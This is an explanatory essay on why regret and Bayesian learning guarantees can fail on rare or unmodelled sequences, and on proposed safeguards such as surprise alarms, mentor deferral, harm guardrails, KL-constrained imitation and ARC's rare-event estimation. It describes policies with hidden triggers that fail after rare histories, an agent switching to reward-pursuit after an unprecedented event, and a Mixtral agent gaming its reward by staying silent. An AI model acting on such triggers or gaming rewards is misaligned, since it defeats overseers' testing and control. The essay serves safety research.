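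This slows learning. For two actions, a million turns and a memory of one turn, an older bound for EXP3 gives a best block length of about 74 turns. The policy regret is then at most about 40,400, or 4% of the turns, whereas the hindsight regret of ordinary EXP3 is at most about 3,100. In general, the bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. The method also requires the effects of past actions to fade quickly. If the Morse-code promises are true, their effects last for thousands of turns, so the method would need far longer blocks and correspondingly more turns. The benchmark is still a fixed action, so the bound doesn't compare the method with strategies such as "play Y until turn 1,000 and then X".

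### Forecasts on every sequence

Bayesian prediction also has a guarantee on every sequence, the bound on logarithmic loss described earlier. In natural logarithms, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior weight w by at most ln(1/w). As *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out, this bound is constant, so unlike Hedge's, it doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

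The two guarantees are closely related. With this loss, e^(−loss) is the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Hedge therefore updates its weights by Bayes' rule when η = 1 and it starts from the prior weights. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes Hedge's weights as posteriors in the same sense.

The log-loss bound has little value when every hypothesis does badly. For example, a mixture might contain eleven coins with biases of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, all equally likely at first. On a thousand bits of 010101…, the fair coin does best, with a loss of 693. The mixture's loss is about 695.5, which is within the bound, but its forecasts are no better than the fair coin's, which give each bit a probability of one half. A forecaster that predicted the alternation with certainty would have had zero loss. If the class also contained the alternating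 sequence with a weight of 1%, the mixture's loss would never exceed 4.61, however long the sequence.

The bound also covers only forecasts, whereas Hedge's bound applies directly to the cost of playing Y.

### Experts that no mixture can combine

The term ln(1/w) is finite only if the hypothesis's prior weight w is positive, and no prior can give positive weight to every member of an uncountable class. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, studies classes of any size and finds that how well Bayesian mixtures can do depends on whether the class contains the truth.

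If the class contains the true distribution, Bayesian prediction is nearly as good as any other method. For any class and any rival predictor, some mixture of countably many members has an expected loss at most about 8 log₂ n bits higher than the rival's after n observations, whichever member is true. For a million observations, that is about 160 bits, plus a smaller term.

If the truth may lie outside the class, the hypotheses in it serve as experts that the predictor competes with, and every Bayesian mixture of them can fail even though a simple predictor succeeds. In Ryabko's example, the possible observations are 0, 1 and 2. The example uses all the sequences of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s settles at, say, 11%. Each sequence has its own expert, which forecasts a 1 with probability 11% as long as the observations match that sequence. After the first mismatch, the expert assigns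 probability 1 to every later observation being a 2.

Each expert loses about half a bit per observation on its own sequence. A coin with an 11% chance of 1 does equally well on all these sequences, and mixing in a few other simple forecasts covers the endless runs of 2s, so a good predictor exists. But a Bayesian can use only the experts themselves, and after n observations only those whose sequences match so far help. Such a sequence can begin in about 2^(n/2) typical ways, so on an average sequence the matching experts share a prior weight of only about 2^(−n/2). They also give the observations a probability of about 2^(−n/2). The mixture multiplies these two factors, so it loses at least a full bit per observation on some of the sequences, twice as much as the coin.

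A countable class cannot fail this way, because the extra loss relative to each member is a constant. The example is artificial, but Ryabko argues that the problem also affects other ways of combining experts. Each expert already gives the data very little probability, and any method that must also divide its weight among so many experts gives the data even less.

Ryabko therefore advises making the class large enough to contain the truth, even if part of the sequence then becomes unpredictable. For example, if prices follow a pattern only after a sharp drop, the class should describe that pattern and allow arbitrary sequences the rest of the time. The arbitrary part can be modeled as fair coin flips. This is sensible advice for forecasting, but it does not remove failure modes, because any particular long stretch of the arbitrary part still has a tiny probability under the fair-coin model.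 A learning guarantee under that model therefore still permits a policy to play Y after such a stretch.

### Who survives in a market

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare Bayesian and regret-minimising investors. On each turn, one of several states occurs, with fixed probabilities that the investors don't know. Each asset pays out in only one state, and the investors divide all their wealth among the assets. Wealth multiplies from turn to turn, so its logarithm adds up like a log loss. An investor's regret is the gap between its log wealth and that of the best fixed division in hindsight. The difference between two investors' regrets is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth, apart from a constant that depends on their starting wealth. This means an investor keeps a share of the market only if its regret never exceeds any rival's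 by more than a constant.

If a Bayesian investor's finite list of hypotheses includes the true probabilities, with prior weight w, its wealth is always at least w times what it would have been had it invested according to those probabilities from the start. This is the log-loss bound expressed in terms of wealth. The Bayesian's expected regret never exceeds a fixed limit. The regret of standard regret-minimising algorithms keeps growing, and even growth as slow as the logarithm of T is enough to ruin them, because an investor whose regret is higher by ln T has only 1/T as much wealth.

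The result reverses if the truth is missing from the Bayesian's list, however close the nearest hypothesis is. Suppose the true probabilities are 70% and 30%, and the nearest hypothesis gives 80% and 20%. The Bayesian becomes certain of that hypothesis and loses about 0.028 in log wealth per turn compared with an investor who knows the truth. After a thousand turns, the Bayesian has less than a trillionth of that investor's wealth. Any investor whose average regret goes to zero will eventually drive the Bayesian out of the market.

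This may take a long time. If the nearest hypothesis is off by ε, Easley and colleagues estimate that the Bayesian can hold half the wealth for on the order of 1/ε² turns against a rival that knows the truth, and 1/ε⁴ turns against one whose regret grows as √T. In the second case, an error of one percentage point leaves the Bayesian ahead for up to about 25 million turns. In a simulation with the 80% hypothesis, the Bayesian held at least half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 turns before losing nearly everything. Its rival had a list of options that included the true probabilities, so the simulation is weaker evidence about missing hypotheses than the theorem, which also covers rivals with no such list.

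The Bayesian's ruin depends heavily on compounding. An agent whose losses add up instead would lose little by forecasting 80% where 70% was right, and it would often choose the same actions. The market is also an easy test, because the states are independent draws and some fixed division of wealth is the best possible strategy. If two states alternated, the best fixed division would be half and half. A Bayesian certain of a fair coin would then have no regret, and neither kind of investor would have to detect the pattern.

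Easley and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their investor follows the Bayesian's choices while running a regret-minimising algorithm in the background, and switches permanently to the algorithm if the Bayesian falls too far behind. The threshold for switching rises roughly as √T, so bad luck rarely triggers a switch when the Bayesian is right. Expected regret stays bounded if the truth is on the list, and average regret goes to zero on every sequence if it isn't.

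In this market, the log-loss bound gives an even simpler solution. The investor can put half its starting wealth into each strategy and never move money between them. It then always has at least half of what the better strategy alone would have produced, so on every sequence its regret exceeds the lower of the two strategies' regrets by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. This works because the investor can follow both strategies at once. An agent that has to choose a single action on each turn can't do this, so it must either randomise, as Hedge does, or decide when to stop trusting its hypotheses.

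## What should an agent do when every hypothesis is surprised?

An agent could track how well its hypotheses predict, and change its behaviour when they all do badly. To do this, it needs a way to tell whether its hypotheses are wrong or the observations were just unlikely, and a safer behaviour to switch to.

### Measuring surprise

Low probability alone can't be the alarm, because every long sequence of coin flips is improbable. A better measure is randomness deficiency, which compares how improbable a string x is under a hypothesis μ with how hard the string is to describe:

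d(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − K(x),

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of its shortest program. (Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, also let the program consult μ, which makes little difference if μ is simple.) For a thousand typical coin flips, both terms are about 1,000 and the deficiency is close to 0. For a thousand bits of 010101…, the first term is still 1,000, but a program of perhaps 50 bits prints the string, so the deficiency is about 950.

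A true hypothesis rarely produces a large deficiency. Under μ, the average of 2 to the power d(x) is

Σ μ(x) · 2^d(x) = Σ 2^(−K(x)) ≤ 1,

where the last step holds if no program is the beginning of another. A positive quantity that averages at most 1 can exceed 2ᵏ with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the deficiency exceeds k bits with at most that probability. A fair coin therefore produces a deficiency above 20 bits less than once in a million tries.

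For a class of hypotheses, we can use the smallest deficiency under any member. *On the concept of Bernoulliness* (Vovk, 2016) does this for coins of every bias. A thousand zeros then don't count as surprising, because their deficiency is at most 1.4 bits under a coin that shows 1 with probability 1/1000. But a thousand alternating bits are extremely improbable under every coin, so they still count as surprising.

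In a very broad class, some hypothesis always fits. For any thousand bits, some finite-state machine prints exactly those bits, so the smallest deficiency over all such machines is never large. Andrei Kolmogorov's solution was to count only hypotheses with short descriptions. Vereshchagin and Shen explain that some strings have a large deficiency under every simple hypothesis, but that a simple random process almost never produces one, because the process itself would be a simple hypothesis that fits. They call it a philosophical question whether such strings occur in the real world.

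The deficiency under the universal prior M can't exceed a fixed constant, because M gives every string x a probability of at least a constant times 2^(−K(x)). The deficiency under M therefore gives no warning, even on the incomputable sequences where a policy can still fail.

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Searching for shorter programs can lower the estimate, but it can't prove in general that no shorter one exists. A file compressor gives only an upper bound on K(x), and so a lower bound on the deficiency. If it shrinks a thousand bits to 300, the deficiency under a fair coin is at least about 700. A string that it can't shrink may still have a pattern. For example, an ordinary compressor can't shrink the binary digits of π, although a short program prints them.

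### An alarm that bets

An agent needs a test that it can repeat on every turn without eventually raising a false alarm. In one such test, an imaginary gambler uses a rival forecast to bet against the hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 unit of wealth. After each observation, that wealth is multiplied by the probability the rival forecast gave the observation, divided by the probability the hypothesis gave it.

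If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that its wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the agent watches. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) extends this to classes of hypotheses, and *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses it to monitor models that allow a set of processes, as laws do.

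Suppose the rival forecast gives each bit a 90% chance of differing from the one before. On 010101…, the gambler's wealth against a fair coin is multiplied by 1.8 each turn after the first, and passes 1,000 at the thirteenth observation. By then it has also passed 1,000 against every other coin. The agent can then reject the whole class with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, seventeen turns before the policy that waits for thirty alternating bits switches to Y.

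The same gambler would go broke on the square-free sequence, where about 43% of pairs of neighbouring bits are equal. The agent could divide the starting wealth among a million gamblers with different forecasts. If only one of them bets on alternation, the alarm comes after 37 observations instead of 13. But these forecasts are a second hypothesis class, and the alarm misses any pattern that none of the gamblers can exploit.

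The alarm may also come too late. Suppose the observations are fair coin flips for a thousand turns and then start to alternate. The gambler's wealth falls by an average factor of 0.6 per turn on fair flips, so it has lost nearly everything by the time the alternation starts, and it would need about 880 alternations to reach 1,000. One solution is to start a new gambler on every turn with a small share of the original wealth. If the gambler that starts on turn s gets 1/(s(s + 1)) of that wealth, the alarm comes after about 36 alternations.

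The false promises in Morse code are harder to detect. Some hypotheses are never ruled out by broken promises, so a test that requires every hypothesis to fail would never raise an alarm. The agent could instead test its mixture, which gives each promise a 50% chance of being kept. A gambler who always bets that the promise will be broken doubles its wealth each time, so after ten broken promises it has more than 1,000 times its starting wealth. But the tenth promise isn't due until turn 10¹², far beyond the expected lifespan of an agent with γ = 0.9999.

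### Abandoning the prior

Economists have studied what people do after an event they considered nearly impossible. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) gives the example of an investor who relies on one economic model until a financial crisis that was very unlikely under that model. The investor then doubts the model and looks for another.

In the formal version, the agent gives a weight to each conceivable prior but uses only the one with the highest weight. If that prior gave the new information a probability above a threshold ε, the agent updates that prior by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the agent updates the weights on all the priors by Bayes' rule and adopts the prior that now has the highest weight. Ortoleva proves that an agent behaves this way exactly when it satisfies some standard conditions and a new one that rules out circular changes of belief.

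The model predicts that an agent will react too little at first and then change its forecast suddenly. Suppose an agent gives 90% weight to a fair coin and 10% to the sequence 010101…, and ε is 1%. After six alternating bits, which have a 1.6% probability under the fair coin, the agent still gives the next bit in the pattern a 50% chance. The seventh bit takes the probability below 1%, so the agent switches to the other prior and becomes certain that the pattern will continue. An ordinary Bayesian's forecast would rise only from 94% to 97% after that bit.

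A threshold on probability doesn't work well for a long history. Every sequence of seven flips has a probability below 1% under a fair coin, so with a 1% threshold the agent always uses whichever prior has the highest weight from the seventh flip on, whether or not anything strange has happened. If the agent applied the threshold to each observation separately, it would never abandon the fair coin, which gives every bit a probability of one half. Randomness deficiency or a betting alarm would be a better trigger. Neither would help the agent choose a replacement, though, because the new prior has to come from those it already considered conceivable.

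Switching priors also makes an agent inconsistent over time, so it can be led to accept, one by one, a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Weinstein (2010) shows in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* that these losses are small if the agent switches only rarely. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) find in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that some non-Bayesian rules outperform Bayesian updating when the truth is missing from the class.

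### Becoming more cautious

An agent can also keep its hypotheses and trust them less. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that updates its models by Bayes' rule but suspects that all of them are wrong. It values an action at the average, over its models q, of

min over p of [expected payoff under p + R(p‖q)/λ],

where R is relative entropy, a measure of how far the distribution p is from q. In effect, an adversary may replace each model with a worse one, but pays a penalty for moving far from the original. If the concern λ is near 0, the agent acts like a Bayesian. If λ is very large, it plans for the worst case.

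The concern depends on how well the models have explained the past. After t turns it is

λ = LLR/(c · t),

where c is a positive constant and LLR is the logarithm of how much more probable the data are under the best of a much wider set of distributions than under the agent's best model.

One of Lanzani's examples shows why this helps. An agent can bet on heads or tails and win or lose 1, or it can stay out and get 0. The probability of heads is 90% in one of its models and 40% in the other, but the true probability is 60%. The 40% model fits better, so a Bayesian ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per turn on average. For the cautious agent, λ settles at about 0.081/c. Staying out becomes better than betting on tails once λ is above ln 1.5, or about 0.405, so the agent stops betting if c is below 0.2.

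Lanzani proves that for any small tolerance, some value of c gives the agent two long-run guarantees that hold to within that tolerance. Its average payoff is at least what it could secure against every possible outcome, and if one of its models is close enough to the truth, it does as well as the best action. Both guarantees require that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, which excludes bandit problems. Rules that always make concern grow much faster or much slower than under this rule fail in some problems.

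If behaviour settles, an agent that is too forgiving ends up acting like a Bayesian who believes the best-fitting model, and one that is too demanding ends up planning for the worst case. Behaviour may also cycle. For example, a central bank follows a cautious policy whose results its models explain well, so it gains confidence and tries a bolder one. The models explain the bolder policy's results badly, so the bank returns to the cautious policy. The theory also fits a finding Lanzani cites, that about 40% of people thought of a complicated tax schedule as linear, but 20% fewer acted on that belief.

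The agent's models may not include the truth, but the wider set used to judge them must. In every process in that set, each outcome depends only on the current action and chance. For an oblivious environment with two outcomes, these processes are just coins. An agent whose models include a fair coin would therefore see a perfect fit on 010101…, and its concern would fall to zero.

### Asking a mentor

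*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can hand its decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. On each turn, the agent lists its hypotheses in descending order of posterior weight until they cover a fraction β of the total, say 95%. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those hypotheses. Next, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how well the mentor would do if both were true. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

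With probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would, and the chance that it asks for help goes to 0. There is also a safety theorem about any event E that is not too hard to detect. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is a positive constant that depends on E. If E has never happened, only the mentor is likely to bring it about. Nobody has to specify in advance which events are bad.

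The proof uses a version of the "hell" environment from the dogmatic prior, in which E leads to zero reward forever. Until E happens, the ratio of this environment's weight to the true environment's weight stays fixed at c. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always considers this hypothesis and will not risk E. β may have to be extremely close to 1. For example, if w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1.

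All these theorems assume that the true environment is in the agent's class of environments, and the performance results also assume that the mentor's policy is in a separate class of policies. Cohen and Hutter consider the first assumption harmless if the class contains all computable environments, but concede that the resulting agent is intractable.

If the assumption fails, the agent may not ask for help when it should. It becomes cautious because a leading hypothesis predicts a bad outcome, not because all the leading hypotheses have predicted poorly. After the 100-bit message described earlier, a single hypothesis holds nearly all the posterior weight. With β at 95%, the agent would consider only that hypothesis when planning, however poorly it had predicted the message.

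### A bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar set of leading hypotheses to block dangerous actions. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ, on every turn and for every action,

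true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any hypothesis in the set.

A guardrail can therefore reject any action that is too dangerous under at least one hypothesis in the set. The bound works because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior weight, so the true hypothesis never leaves the set.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and the bandit often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the hypotheses' estimates of harm.

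The true hypothesis was always among the 1,024 in this experiment, and every version of the bound requires it to have positive prior weight. Suppose instead that every hypothesis is a coin-flip model that assigns zero probability to harm from Y, but Y causes an explosion after a thousand alternating bits. The highest estimate of harm is zero, so the guardrail allows Y. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether similar bounds could rest on partial explanations of the data, which might remove the need for one complete and correct hypothesis.

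### Staying close to an imitator

Another way to restrain an agent is to penalise it for departing from a trusted policy. Developers of language models do something like this when they train a model to earn rewards while keeping it close to an earlier model that imitates human text. They measure the distance by the KL divergence (relative entropy) between the two policies.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is a weak constraint in new situations if the trusted policy is a Bayesian imitation of humans under a universal prior. Take any hypothesis about how the humans behave, and any event E that has never happened. Under a second hypothesis, they behave in exactly the same way until E, then do whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward. If the second hypothesis takes Δ more bits to write down, its weight is at least about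 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. No data from before E can change this ratio.

Once E happens, the agent can therefore switch to pursuing reward with a one-time increase of about Δ bits in divergence, even if the real humans would never do so. Δ is small when E and the reward are both simple to describe and the program can specify its target value in few bits. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events more complex, but the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

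An experiment with the language model Mixtral supports part of the argument. The agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a simulated student's replies sounded. It had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply got a middling score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent after that added little. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would look like this. They acknowledge that neither the model nor the training was strong enough to test the full theorem.

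One proposal is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with whatever probability is left over. If the true description of the human's behaviour is among the leading hypotheses, an agent that stays within a given divergence of this imitator also stays within that divergence of the human. No one yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently.

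This again requires the truth to be in the class. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the same kind of imitator, argues that this assumption is easier to meet because the imitator can be bigger than the person it imitates. A commenter replied that the correct description of a person might have a prior weight below 2 to the power −10¹⁴. In the worst case, the number of requests for help is inversely proportional to that weight. For example, with N equally likely hypotheses and N dangerous decisions, any one of the decisions might be the one where all the wrong hypotheses agree on a catastrophic action, so the agent has to ask every time.

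Another commenter proposed an algorithm that needs far fewer requests if hypotheses that deliberately mislead the agent have a small total weight. It needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ requests, where ε is the total weight of the misleading hypotheses and δ is a lower limit on the weight of the truth. The first commenter thought ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the algorithm useless in practice.

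### A fallback nobody has tested

In the X/Y task, an agent could respond to any alarm by playing X, which is safe in every environment. But an agent that knows X is always safe doesn't need an alarm. In other tasks, people choose a fallback because it has worked in situations they understand, so it may not work in the poorly understood situations where an alarm is most useful.

A mentor may understand the new situation no better than the agent. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem does not rule out a catastrophe caused by the mentor, so the theorem helps only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause one. Cohen and Hutter also warn against relying on a supervisor to step in when the agent is about to make a mistake. The supervisor may not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves.

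Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In the exploding bandit, the episode ends if the guardrail rejects every action, but a system in charge of something important can't always stop without causing harm. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter worried that all the well-behaved systems might block at the same time. This seems especially likely if they share the same hypotheses, because one unexpected event would then cause them all to block.

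An agent that asks for help whenever all its hypotheses fail may also never stop asking. Cohen and Hutter's proof that requests for help become rare relies on the agent eventually learning to predict its environment. If the class doesn't contain the true environment, more observations may not improve the agent's predictions. The mentor then has to stay available until someone adds a hypothesis that predicts better.

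## Would a real learning procedure produce such a policy?

The examples so far prove that some policies satisfy a learning guarantee and still fail on simple sequences, but not that any learning procedure would find such a policy. Matolcsi raises this objection himself, calling his 010101… example contrived and asking why an agent would fail in that particular way. But he wants provable guarantees, and one counterexample is enough to show that low regret does not provide them. To judge how likely a real agent is to fail this way, we also need to know which policies learning procedures tend to produce.

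### A preference for simple policies

A policy that plays X except after some trigger needs a longer program than one that always plays X. Suppose a learning procedure chooses among policies that did equally well in training, and each extra bit of program length halves a policy's chance of being chosen. If it takes 10 bits to introduce an exception and 15 more to describe the trigger "the observations have alternated from the start", the faulty policy is about 34 million times less likely to be chosen than the one that always plays X. Even together, all policies with a single exception have at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the chance of the policy that always plays X, as long as no trigger's description is the beginning of another's.

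This penalty is a good reason to doubt that an arbitrary trigger would appear by accident in the X/Y task. However, it is smallest for simple patterns, which are the most worrying triggers because real processes are more likely to produce them. Alternation takes perhaps 15 bits to specify, while a random thousand-bit string takes about a thousand. More training doesn't increase the penalty if the trigger never occurs in training, because both policies then have the same record.

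A preference for short programs also favors policies that leave out exceptions the agent needs. Suppose the losses of X and Y swap whenever the last thirty observations have alternated. Under any coin, this happens on fewer than two turns in a billion, so always playing X has almost no regret. A simplicity preference selects this policy because it is the simplest, but in an alternating world the policy chooses the wrong action on every turn after the thirtieth.

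### Natural algorithms

In the hot-stove dispute, Kosoy argued that a natural algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the observations and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. In the X/Y task, X is the best action under every hypothesis, so such an algorithm never plays Y, as long as its policy is also sensible after histories that the chosen hypothesis rules out.

When hypotheses recommend different actions, the algorithm's behaviour depends on how it measures fit. If it only compares hypotheses with each other, it follows the one that fits the history best, even if that one fits poorly. After the false promises in Morse code, this means playing Y. If it requires each hypothesis to predict well in absolute terms, a strange history may rule out all of them, and the algorithm then needs another rule for choosing an action.

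Some natural algorithms have failure modes that nobody deliberately added. For example, playing whichever action has the lowest total loss so far takes one line of code. It works well when the agent sees every action's loss and the losses are independent draws with fixed probabilities, but it fails on the alternating losses described earlier. Independent draws would almost never produce that sequence for long, so requiring low regret under hypotheses with independent draws doesn't rule the algorithm out. A simple, natural design is evidence against arbitrary triggers, but it doesn't protect an agent from weaknesses in its learning rule.

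### What good performance implies about a policy

Matolcsi suggests looking for an answer in selection theorems, which derive facts about a policy's structure from how well it performs. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves several for agents that bet on what they will observe. Each bet specifies a sequence of actions and an event, and the agent bets for or against the event happening after those actions. Its regret is the shortfall in its chance of winning, as a share of the best possible chance:

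regret = w · 4m/(1 + 2m),

where w is the probability that the agent takes the wrong side, and m is the distance between the event's probability and one half. An agent that always bets against an event with a 90% probability wins 10% of the time instead of 90%, so its regret is 8/9.

Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can bet on the wrong side when an event's probability is far from 50%. If its average regret is 1% and every event has a probability of at least 90% or at most 10%, it bets on the wrong side at most about 1.1% of the time. The agent's memory must also distinguish histories that call for opposite bets, because if it treats two such histories alike, it will do badly after at least one of them. An observer who varies the odds of the bets can recover approximate probabilities from the agent's choices.

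These results barely restrict behaviour after rare histories, because regret is an average over histories drawn from a chosen distribution. If a fair coin generates each bit, histories that begin with thirty alternating bits have a total probability below two in a billion. An agent could lose every bet after them and add less than two billionths to its average regret. Nayebi also proves that, as regret approaches zero, two agents that remember only what they need for their bets must have equivalent memories, but this applies only to histories that the evaluation can produce.

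One of the theorems gives every transition equal weight, however rarely it occurs. It covers environments in which the agent sees the full state, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Even with equal weighting, an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has ten million possible transitions (combinations of state, action and next state), so a complete mistake about one of them changes the average error by only one part in ten million.

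Other theorems assume that the agent is competent at every goal in some family. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends a result of this kind to policies that act at random and to environments that the agent sees only partly. It shows that one can extract an approximate model of the environment from any sufficiently capable policy. But the extracted model doesn't determine how the agent behaves after every history. An agent could predict 010101… perfectly and still play Y. Applying the theorem also requires showing that the agent is competent at every goal in the family, including any that depend on rare events.

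### Why testing misses rare failures

Suppose a policy switches to Y after forty alternating observations, starting with 0. A fair coin produces that sequence with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹², so a billion simulated runs have about a 0.1% chance of including this failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, a tester needs about three trillion runs, which would take roughly 100 years at a thousand runs per second. If a billion runs produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below three in a billion, which is about 3,000 times the actual rate.

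Such a small probability can still matter if people use a system often enough. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day in a system that answers a million queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure with a probability of 10⁻¹² would happen about once every three years.

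The probability can also rise sharply when conditions change. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The policy above is even more sensitive. If each observation has a 90% chance of differing from the one before, the probability of forty alternating observations starting with 0 is about 0.8%, roughly nine billion times the probability under a fair coin. If the observations always alternate starting with 0, the policy is certain to fail.

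### Estimating what sampling cannot reach

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate such probabilities without waiting for a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods on small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) from eight sources, such as English text and Python code. The rare event was the network ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next.

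They found the true probabilities by running each network on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling usually finds no examples of such a token in that many runs, so it estimates 0 and cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

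Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then reweights them to correct for the change. For example, to estimate the chance of forty alternating coin flips, we could sample from the source that alternates 90% of the time. About 0.8% of samples would match, and we would weight each match by about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the ratio of its probabilities under the two sources. The average would be correct, at about 9 × 10⁻¹³. This works well because we already know which pattern to look for. Wu and Hilton instead used gradients, which estimate how changing each input token would affect the target token's score. One method changes the probabilities of the input tokens separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

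The remaining two methods extrapolate from the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the activity just before the output into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 samples would give about 4.3 billion.

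Both importance-sampling methods gave better estimates than quadratic logit decomposition, while fitting a bell curve did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Of the two importance-sampling methods, changing tokens separately worked better on the smaller networks and the random walk worked better on the larger ones. But search can fail completely when nobody can construct an input that triggers the event, even if the event's probability is easy to estimate by other means.

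The ranking also depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their score was undefined for estimates of 0, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used a score that needs no such adjustment. They found that the importance-sampling methods often returned 0 for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition gave estimates that were too high.

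Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many examples of internal activity, discards those furthest from producing the target token, replaces them with slightly varied copies of the rest, and repeats this until enough examples produce the token. If a tenth survive in each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. The method had less overall bias than quadratic logit decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted roughly equally, it scored better on two of the three networks and about the same on the third. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition scored better because it tends to overestimate, which a tester looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer.

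All these experiments covered only single-token outputs, and the tokens in each input were independent. An agent's failure may depend on a long series of actions and observations. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about are probably of this kind.

### Using the structure of the network

Knowing how a policy works can make sampling unnecessary. Anyone who reads the forty-observation policy's program can see what triggers it and calculate 2⁻⁴⁰ directly. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe's probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million runs in total.

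ARC hopes to do this for neural networks, whose structure is usually too complicated for people to read. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that an algorithm given a suitable explanation of a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time. The algorithm must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Even if a network outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, the algorithm needs a structural reason to expect a 1 on any other input.

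*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example for networks with random weights. Its algorithms start with a known distribution of inputs and approximate how each layer transforms it, without running any individual inputs. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events.

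A network with random weights has no learned failure modes to find, though. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, expects estimation to be much harder for trained networks because an algorithm must find and use the structure training has created. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes recording this structure as it forms during training, but says ARC's researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

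If these methods succeed, developers could train a network to reduce its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this mostly means finding failures and training on them, as developers already do. Methods based on internal structure might also reduce failures that nobody has found an example of.

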